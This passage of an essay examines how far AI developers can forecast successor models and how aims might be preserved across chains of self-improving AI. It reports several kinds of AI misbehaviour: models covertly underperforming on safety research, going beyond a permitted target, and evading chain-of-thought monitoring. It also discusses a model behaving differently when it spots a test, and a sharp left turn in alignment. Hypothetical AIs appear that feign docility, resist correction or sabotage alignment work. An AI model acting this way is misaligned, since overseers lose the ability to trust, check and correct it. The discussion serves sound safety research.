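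Nobody can calculate an agent's CMP in advance, because it depends on agents that don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of every agent in the clade so far. For example, suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 5 and its two children pass 4 and 3, while agent B passes 4 and its two children pass 5 and 6. A has the better score, but its clade has passed 12 tests out of 30 and B's has passed 15, so the system will usually choose to extend B's line.

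To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues looked at how well each agent's best descendant had done once the searches had finished. They calculated how closely different measures would have predicted this, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Measures based on the agent's own score had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44. The clade estimate had correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, with more weight given to predictions based on more test results.

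A correlation of 0.27 to 0.44 is only slightly better than chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two agents will have the better best descendant between 59% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the clade estimate, the figure is between 72% and 78%.

Part of this difference is probably due to noise. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will typically score about 6 percentage points too high or too low on a set of 60, which is a lot when the best agent in the experiment beat the first by only 17 points. The clade estimate pools many more tests, so luck affects it less. Testing each agent on more tasks would remove this part of the problem but wouldn't reveal which agents were dead ends.

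A designer that always chooses the best-looking successor is therefore likely to pass over some that would have led further. It would do better to keep several candidates and build a few descendants from each before choosing one. This lets it look two or three generations ahead, but only by building those generations. For an agent with no descendants, the clade estimate provides no information beyond the agent's own score.

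Choosing parents this way seems to help, but only modestly so far. Starting from an agent that solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced one that solved 34, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. It also used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, though part of that reduction came from running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer search on all 500 tasks, it raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

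Wang and colleagues also prove that a system which knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters and that finding proofs uses no resources. If there were any way to know each candidate's true CMP, a designer in this simplified setting could choose well using that number alone, without detailed plans for later generations.

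*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) investigates whether a system can build the next agent by inspecting the code of existing ones and combining their mechanisms, without testing candidates on tasks. This is closer to designing from an understanding of how agents work, which would be necessary for planning several generations in detail. But the system still builds only one generation at a time.

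### Whether task skill carries over to self-improvement

An agent that gets better at coding tasks may also get better at modifying itself, because both involve writing code. This isn't true of most other work. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poetry, which wouldn't necessarily make it better at editing its own program.

A hyperagent is a program with two parts. The task agent carries out tasks, and the meta agent modifies both the task agent and itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people determined what kind of change each agent was to make. A hyperagent can rewrite this procedure too.

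The researchers first let hyperagents improve at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and at designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. They then moved the best hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. To measure how well a meta agent could improve task agents, they stopped it from changing itself and gave it 50 rounds to produce better ones. Its score was the increase in accuracy from the first task agent to the best one.

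| What the researchers transferred | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| The task agent | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| The meta agent | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The meta agent accounted for almost all the benefit, so the skill that carried over was mainly in making improvements. The task agent might have contributed in some runs, since its interval is very wide and there were only five runs of each kind.

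Comparing the hyperagents with the older Darwin Gödel Machine shows the same thing more clearly. When the researchers adapted the older system by hand to paper review and robotics, its agents did nearly as well at those tasks as the hyperagents. But when those agents moved to grading mathematics, their median gain was zero, which would have been almost impossible to predict from the two systems' task scores. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the older agents still had to follow a fixed procedure for deciding what to change.

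The task agents started at zero because their answers weren't in the required format, so some of the 0.63 gain came from fixing the format. A grading program designed by people scored 0.67 on the same problems.

The successful meta agents had learned to track the scores of earlier versions and write notes on what had gone wrong. One meta agent noted that version 55 was the most accurate at predicting which papers a conference would accept, but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced. It planned to combine the two. When a later version accepted 94% of the papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the agent concluded that it had overcorrected, wrote stricter rules for rejecting papers and aimed for an accuracy of 62–64%. These plans drew on experience but extended only to the next version.

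It is also unclear how long the advantage lasts. When Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents continue to modify themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached a median score of 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers say their results don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. The underlying language models, the tasks and, in the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed.

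### Extrapolating from small models to large ones

Training a leading language model costs too much for a company to make eighty of them and keep the best. Before training a large model, developers instead train much smaller ones in the same way, measure how performance changes with size, and extrapolate to the large model.

The quantity that they can predict best is the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the following curve to a series of small models:

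*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is the amount of computing used in training, *L* is the loss, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove. The exponent *b* is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as *C* grows. For example, if the loss is 0.8 above its minimum after one unit of computing, 0.4 after 100 units and 0.2 after 10,000, the curve predicts 0.1 after a million.

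Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted a result of that training very accurately, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. As GPT-4's designer, OpenAI could predict this result without knowing what the model's weights would be.

Abilities are harder to predict than loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing. But on hindsight neglect, a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed this trend and got nearly everything right.

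One reason for such surprises is that a task may require many things to go right. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a mistake at any step means failure. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step, it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Steady improvement at each step looks like a sudden jump in ability, and someone who had tested only the weakest model would have seen almost no successes to extrapolate from.

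Research since then has reached mixed conclusions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Later that year, Krajewski and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple curve could predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the amount of computing used in training, provided that the ratio of training data to model size stayed the same. Their models were small by the standards of leading systems, with at most 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

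These findings are compatible, since a curve can predict some test results well under controlled conditions and fail elsewhere. In principle, a good curve could extend several generations ahead, to models a thousand or a million times larger, as long as the design and training method stay the same. But real successors usually come with new data, training methods and tools, and small models can't show the effect of a method that nobody has invented yet, which is Popper's problem again.

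### Extrapolating from one released model to the next

Developers and outside observers can also extrapolate from existing models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score, and Anthropic calculates its own version. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Anthropic's figures, the scores of the company's models rose in a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026.

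The preceding model, Opus 4.6, scored about 153 in February. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, a model released two months later should have scored a little under 156. Mythos Preview scored about 161, so a forecast only one model ahead would have been too low by about four months of progress at that rate. These figures are approximate because the scores in the analysis were read from a graph by eye.

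A reader of the same analysis pointed out that the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, continued the old straight line, and suggested that the jump might have occurred because Mythos was a larger model. Whether the trend had changed therefore depended on which of Anthropic's models one compared. Even with a smooth index and frequent releases, a forecaster must know what the developer will do next to choose the right trend to extend.

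Another reason such an index is little help in predicting the machine after next is that it scores only the agent itself. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic uses the measure, the index's slope reflects what went into building a model and doesn't measure what the model will contribute to later ones. The index therefore can't supply the score the Huxley-Gödel Machine needs, which is one for the agent's descendants.

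Forecasts of the overall pace of progress have also been wrong. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The best available estimate for one leading company was about twice its earlier pace, with AI responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic also makes forecasts for its future models, which outside assessors saw, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of their assessment of the company. Comparing such forecasts with how the models turned out two or three releases later would directly test how far ahead a developer can predict.

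### Properties that change between generations

A forecast can correctly predict a model's abilities without predicting how the model will behave. OpenAI tested whether its models, when given a difficult or impossible task, would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

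Another change between the same two models was less welcome. Developers can often detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could evade this monitoring under some conditions, mostly when testers told it to try, although it broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noted that Astra relied less on its chain of thought than earlier models, and that this shift came months earlier than forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of future AI development.

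OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a third change. GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, while GPT-5.6 Sol had shown hardly any sign of this. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

None of these changes would be visible on a curve of training loss or benchmark scores. A developer might still predict one by testing smaller models for the same behaviour, or by checking a model repeatedly during training, but would need to know which behaviour to test for. That is easier for rule-breaking, which developers already look for, than for a kind of behaviour that no earlier model has shown.

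### Pace and planning horizon

The clearest evidence that AI models are helping to build their successors comes from two leading companies, and it is mixed. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models.

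METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index alone, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain. If both central estimates are right, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

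People were still in charge of the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes most of the acceleration to researchers using AI as an assistant, but describes some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount when, for example, slow experiments still delay everyone.

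The estimate has other limits. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae explains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a similar warning about an earlier acceleration, which began around when companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

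Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at Google DeepMind, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

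The companies may differ, or only their measures may, but both assessments are about pace. If an index rises twice as fast, the steps between models may be twice as large, or the same size but twice as frequent. Either way, we can't tell from the assessments how many future models the developers could describe in advance.

A faster pace could even reduce how far into the future people can forecast. If a company can forecast only its next model, and AI helps it build one every six months instead of every year, its forecasts cover half as much time, although it can still plan one model ahead.

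## Passing on purposes through a chain of successors

A company that can forecast only its next model may still care a great deal about what its tenth will do. It can't design the tenth model, but it can choose a goal for it, or a method for finding a goal, and try to get each model in the chain to pass that on to the next.

### Good's proviso

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He added that people seldom raised this point outside science fiction.

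The condition requires very little foresight from the designers, because the machine will explain to them how to control a mind smarter than their own. But they have to make the machine docile before they can get its advice, and they need a way to tell good advice from bad. A machine that only pretends to be docile could recommend controls that don't work.

Good's condition also covers only one machine. M1 could honestly explain how to control itself and still not know how to control M2, which will be smarter.

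Good's 1965 paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) reports that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover.

Later writers have tried to extend docility, or something like it, to a whole chain of machines. Some want to fix at the start a procedure for finding the right goals, and have every machine keep it. Others would align only the next machine and have it help align the one after.

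### Fixing the procedure at the start

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that an AI should do what people would want it to do if they were wiser. Suppose you ask for box A because you think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gave you box A would follow your instruction but defeat your purpose. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to correct such mistakes for humanity as a whole, by working out what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

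The AI would extrapolate many people's wishes in this way and act only where the results agreed. It would also have to track how far to trust the extrapolation. Yudkowsky named three warning signs: "spread", when the AI can't predict what someone would want; "muddle", when the person's wishes contradict each other; and "distance", when the result would shock the person or be hard for them to understand. He called the procedure an initial dynamic because it could replace itself with something better if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that.

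Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this general approach indirect normativity. The designers specify a method for finding out what is valuable, and a mind better at the task carries it out. Bostrom suggests this because people have been badly wrong about ethics before. If a civilisation that accepted slavery had written its values into a superintelligence, the mistake might have been permanent. He also considers simpler instructions, such as telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, though this would go badly if there were no moral truths or if following them were bad for people.

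This instruction is attractive to a designer with a short planning horizon because it applies to every machine in the chain. Like the farmer's rule of sowing seeds from the tallest plants, it requires no knowledge of how later generations will work. The farmer can measure the plants, but nobody has a list of humanity's extrapolated wishes to compare with the AI's answer. A subtle mistake in the procedure could therefore go unnoticed through every generation.

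The instruction also has to survive each handover, and the Löbian obstacle may prevent a machine from proving that it will. People have to decide whose wishes count and what to do if those wishes still conflict after extrapolation. Arbital's entry on the idea warns that it is not meant for the first advanced AI anyone builds.

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the plan would be wrong even if it worked. People value deciding for themselves, so letting any single agent decide their future would be dehumanising, however benevolent the agent. Cortese also thinks it would be wrong to bind an intelligent machine permanently to values it didn't choose. The objection about permanence is partly mistaken, since Yudkowsky's procedure can replace itself. The objection about self-determination is stronger, because a government that gave people what they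 would want if they were wiser, and ignored what they said they wanted, would not be a democracy.

### Aligning only the next machine

The alternative asks for much less at the start. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described one version with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It repeats three operations:

1. A person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and giving those to several copies of the current AI.
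2. Developers train a new AI to give the answers that the whole team would have given.
3. The new AI replaces the old one, and the person starts again with better assistants.

The hope is that if the current AI is trustworthy, the team will be too, and so will the new AI that learns from the team. Nobody then needs to know what the tenth AI will be like, because each operation only has to preserve alignment from one AI to the next, much as each machine in Chalmers's argument only has to improve on its maker.

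Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, made a related proposal in *A minimum viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that people could build an AI just capable enough to do alignment research better than they can, and aligned enough to be trusted with it. They would then not have to find a method that works for every future system. Leike expected people to find such research easier to judge than to produce. In 2023 OpenAI put him and Ilya Sutskever in charge of a team meant to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years. Both left the company the following year, and the team broke up.

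Using an AI to help align its successor is different from putting that AI in charge. *Being Against Handoverism*, a December 2026 post, reports that Leike rejects the idea that AI companies are quietly planning to hand over control to their AIs. The post argues that the companies' only workable alternative to a handover is not building superintelligent AI.

Each step in the stepwise plan gives the machines a chance to make a mistake and people a chance to notice it. Christiano has argued that mistakes needn't build up. In a 2017 essay on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, he suggested that a sufficiently corrigible AI would help its makers find and remove its remaining faults. If that is right, a roughly corrigible AI would produce a more corrigible successor. If an AI falls short of the required level, though, each successor could be worse than the last.

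### The arithmetic of handovers

Suppose each handover independently preserves the intended aims with probability 0.95. Ten in a row succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The chance that all have succeeded drops below half at the 14th handover, and a chain of a hundred would succeed about one time in 170. For a chain of ten to have a 95% chance of success, each handover would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

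Smaller steps help only if they are a good deal safer. Imagine covering the same distance in 20 half-sized steps:

- If every handover still carries a 5% risk, the chance of success falls from 60% to 36%.
- If halving the step halves the risk, the chance stays at 60%.
- If halving the step cuts the risk to a quarter, the chance rises to 78%.

Checking each successor before it takes over can make a bigger difference. Suppose people test every candidate and replace those that fail, and the tests catch 80% of misaligned candidates without rejecting any good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, all 950 good ones pass, and so do 10 of the 50 bad ones. About 1% of the accepted machines then have the wrong aims, and a chain of ten handovers succeeds about 90% of the time.

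| Assumption | Chance that ten handovers all succeed |
|---|---|
| 5% risk each time, no checks | 60% |
| Tests catch half of the bad successors | 77% |
| Tests catch 80% of them | 90% |
| Tests catch 90% at first, then 10 points fewer each time | 75% |
| Half the risk comes from a single flaw that affects every handover | 75% |
| All the risk comes from a single such flaw | 95% |

Tests could realistically get worse along the chain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in a test, so a situation that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, though not always better. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests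 still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were informative, but a developer can't treat a test score as the true rate of misbehaviour.

Another drawback of repeatedly discarding candidates is that machines whose faults the tests can't detect will still pass. If developers adjust the training until the tests detect no faults, they may produce more of these machines.

People's ability to repair a chain that has gone wrong also matters. Suppose that whenever the latest machine has the wrong aims, people have a 50% chance of correcting them in the next generation. The latest machine will then have the intended aims at least 91% of the time, however long the chain is. Without repair, that chance would fall towards zero. An AI's willingness to be corrected is therefore more valuable than any other single aim, because it lets people fix mistakes about the others. This is close to what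 Good meant by docility. The calculation doesn't account for what a misaligned machine does before people repair it, and a machine that resists correction could reduce the 50% chance to zero.

The last row of the table is 95% because it assumes a 5% chance that a single flaw exists and ruins every handover. If the flaw is absent, the whole chain succeeds. For a given risk at each handover, more chains therefore avoid failure entirely when failures occur together than when they are scattered at random.

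Similarity between AI monitors, however, makes their combined checks less reliable. If five monitors each miss 20% of bad successors independently, all five miss only one in 3,125. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they all miss one in five. A failure can also cause later ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a single misaligned AI with a role in building its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them.

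### Supervision through intermediate models

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a small version of the stepwise plan in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People will one day have to supervise AI smarter than they are, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, which included mistakes.

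They measured how much of the large model's ability survived training on the small model's labels. For example, if the small model gets 60% of the answers right and the large one would get 80% after training on correct answers, a large model that scores 70% after training on the small model's labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

The large models usually did better than their supervisors, so they didn't just copy their supervisors' mistakes. The researchers then tried passing the supervision through models of intermediate size. The smallest model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, which labelled examples for the next, and so on up to the largest.

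| Task | Share of the gap recovered in one step | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% for some small differences in size, close to zero with the weakest supervisors | Clear improvement, especially for the largest models |
| 22 language tasks | Often more than half for the largest models | Small improvement in early experiments |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever over 20% | None |

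Small steps helped in chess because supervision there worked well across small gaps but badly across large ones. In the other two settings, the share of the performance gap recovered didn't shrink as the gap between models grew, so intermediate models had little to fix. Training the large model to favor its own answer when it confidently disagreed with the label helped most on the language tasks. With this change, a GPT-2-level model could supervise GPT-4 and recover nearly 80% of the performance gap.

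These results are mildly encouraging about ability, but they don't directly measure whether successors keep the same aims. The large model had no reason to mislead its supervisor. It had also learned from text written by people who were better at the tasks than the small model was, and a superhuman AI won't have examples of superhuman work to learn from. The task closest to passing on people's wishes, predicting which answers they prefer, had the worst results.

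*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, adds an opponent. They had models of different ability play games in which one side tries to deceive the other or get something past it, and used the results to estimate how a chain of oversight would fare. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next check. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player would normally score ten points to the weaker one's one, the estimated chances of success were:

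- 51.7% for a debate in front of a judge
- 13.5% for the party game Mafia
- 10.0% for finding a hidden backdoor in a program
- 9.4% for a war game

The chances fell further for stronger systems. Whether extra steps help depends on the game, since each one narrows the gap but adds another chance to fail. These figures are far below the 95% in the handover example, but they may be too pessimistic for AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone, since the games assume the stronger model is an adversary.

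### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, that alignment could hold at several levels of intelligence and then fail at the next. He predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would start to generalise to many new areas at once, and the methods that had kept it aligned would stop working. He called this the sharp left turn.

Soares expects an AI's abilities to generalise better than its aims because false beliefs and bad plans will make it fail at whatever it is trying to do, so it is under constant pressure to reason well. No similar pressure corrects its aims, since an AI can be extremely effective in pursuit of almost anything. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, and for a long time their desires served that end fairly well. Once people became intelligent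 enough to transform the world, they invented contraception, which let them satisfy some of those desires without having children.

If Soares is right, nine successful handovers in a row would be little evidence that the tenth will succeed, because the first nine would all have come before the turn. Developers who had used the same method each time would be most confident in it just before it failed.

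Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (2022), separate the argument into three claims: that abilities will generalise far, that earlier alignment methods will then fail, and that people won't be able to intervene. Someone could accept that an AI's abilities will spread quickly to new areas but doubt that it must lose its aims, for instance if it already understood its makers' goals and wanted to preserve them. People are more likely to be able to intervene if the change takes months than if it happens within one training run.

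Quintin Pope disputed the example in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Natural selection acted on genes, while people learned most of what they knew during their own lives, far faster than genes could change. For most of prehistory, nearly all of that knowledge died with them. Once people could pass it on through culture, it accumulated, and their abilities grew faster than natural selection could respond. AI developers train the network itself, so Pope sees no similar store of unused learning that could suddenly be released.

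This is a good explanation of why humans advanced so quickly, but AI developers may be recreating the same conditions. The hyperagents that kept notes on what had worked in earlier versions were accumulating knowledge outside their networks, where training doesn't affect it. Agents that did this across a whole company and taught one another would have something like a culture.

So far, larger models have not obviously become worse aligned. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, gives automated misalignment scores for four of Anthropic's models. The scores fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But larger models are also better at recognising tests, which makes the trend hard to interpret. Soares's argument is also compatible with scores that improve right up to the turn.

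### Can AI do the alignment research?

The stepwise plan requires each AI to help solve a problem its makers couldn't solve alone. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people could trust the result. They can evaluate the research itself or the process that produced it, for example by studying how the AI was trained and whether it behaves honestly in other settings.

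Carlsmith thinks this will be easier for empirical research than for conceptual research. If an AI reports that a new monitor catches more rule-breaking, people can run the monitor to check. If it argues that a training method will still work on a much smarter system, no experiment on today's systems can settle the question, and human experts disagree about such arguments. But a designer planning for the machine after next needs to know whether claims of this second kind are true.

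He suggests automating the empirical work first and using it to get better at detecting deception and judging harder arguments. The greatest danger is an AI that has its own aims and sabotages the research. It could hold back good ideas or leave subtle errors, and it would have a motive to do so if, as Salib argues, a successor with different goals would be its rival. Developers have already seen one model, GPT-6 Astra, do worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

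Carlsmith concludes that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, but could easily fail and might run out of time. If AI speeds up alignment research and capability research equally, alignment researchers must deal with the same number of machines in less time. The plan works better if the AI's labour goes mainly into safety, or if something slows capability research.

According to *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using aligned AIs to monitor and contain misaligned ones. He thinks the present course leads to a rapid loss of control. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set one.

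### Enhancing people between steps

Cortese proposes raising human intelligence along with the machine's. Before improving itself to the next level, the seed AI would have to devise a test that compares its intelligence with people's, then find a way to enhance human brains until they match it. People and the AI would become superintelligent compared with their earlier selves, but never compared with one another.

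This would address the problem of a short planning horizon. If humans can understand only one level beyond their own, they could still examine every machine in the chain, because by the time each one was built, they would have reached the level of its maker.

Including people would obviously slow the chain. Cortese acknowledges that an AI can edit itself like a text file, while changing a brain too quickly might break the continuity between a person's past and future selves. If the AI needed a week for each step and people needed ten years of medical work to catch up, the chain would run about 500 times more slowly, and any competitor that left people out would soon be far ahead.

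The plan also requires the kind of goal Cortese hopes to avoid having to design, one that survives repeated self-improvement. It works only if the AI keeps treating human enhancement as a necessary part of improving itself.

### Limiting how capable the next system can be

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several less drastic restrictions: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a limit on how much capability can increase per month, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some forms of recursive self-improvement. Ord doesn't choose between them, but he explains why large steps are dangerous. If each release is much more capable than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. A large step also widens the gap between the leading company and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more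 likely.

In November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits of this kind on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but only as developers showed that their safeguards were good enough. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on learning technology, dismissed this on his website, under the same title, as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, 2026). His criticism is about right if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone independent does.

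They suggest using perplexity, another way of expressing the training loss, as the yardstick. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. OpenAI's chief scientist argued for this measure in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and published the company's measurements so that others could compare theirs. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a vast amount of data, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence.

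Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can forecast perplexity unusually well, so a company could tell before an expensive training run whether the model was likely to cross a limit.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises solving problems and writing code. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

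| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, a gain that would have taken about 17 months at the rate Anthropic's models used to improve.

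凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, describes Kaplan's two other objections. A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

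These are strong objections to a limit based only on loss. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, would combine loss with other measurements, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two matter more for a chain of successors, because they concern whether people can still check the next machine and how soon it will arrive. They are also harder to measure than loss, as METR's very uncertain estimates for Anthropic showed.

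### Waiting between steps

A limit can also apply to the speed of improvement. Anthropic's chief executive argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines possible legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

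Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. As a voluntary experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that this delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

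In Ord's terms, a waiting period sets a minimum generation time, which makes a singularity impossible. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. If each generation improved ability by 10%, the yearly gain could be at most 46%, 77% or about twelvefold, respectively. But a wait doesn't limit the size of each step, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger ones. People and older models can also keep building the next system during the wait.

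This is why the likely delays are shorter than the waits suggest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled them, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
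| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The forecast for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland likes the idea of waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with limits on the computing power companies can use for AI research.

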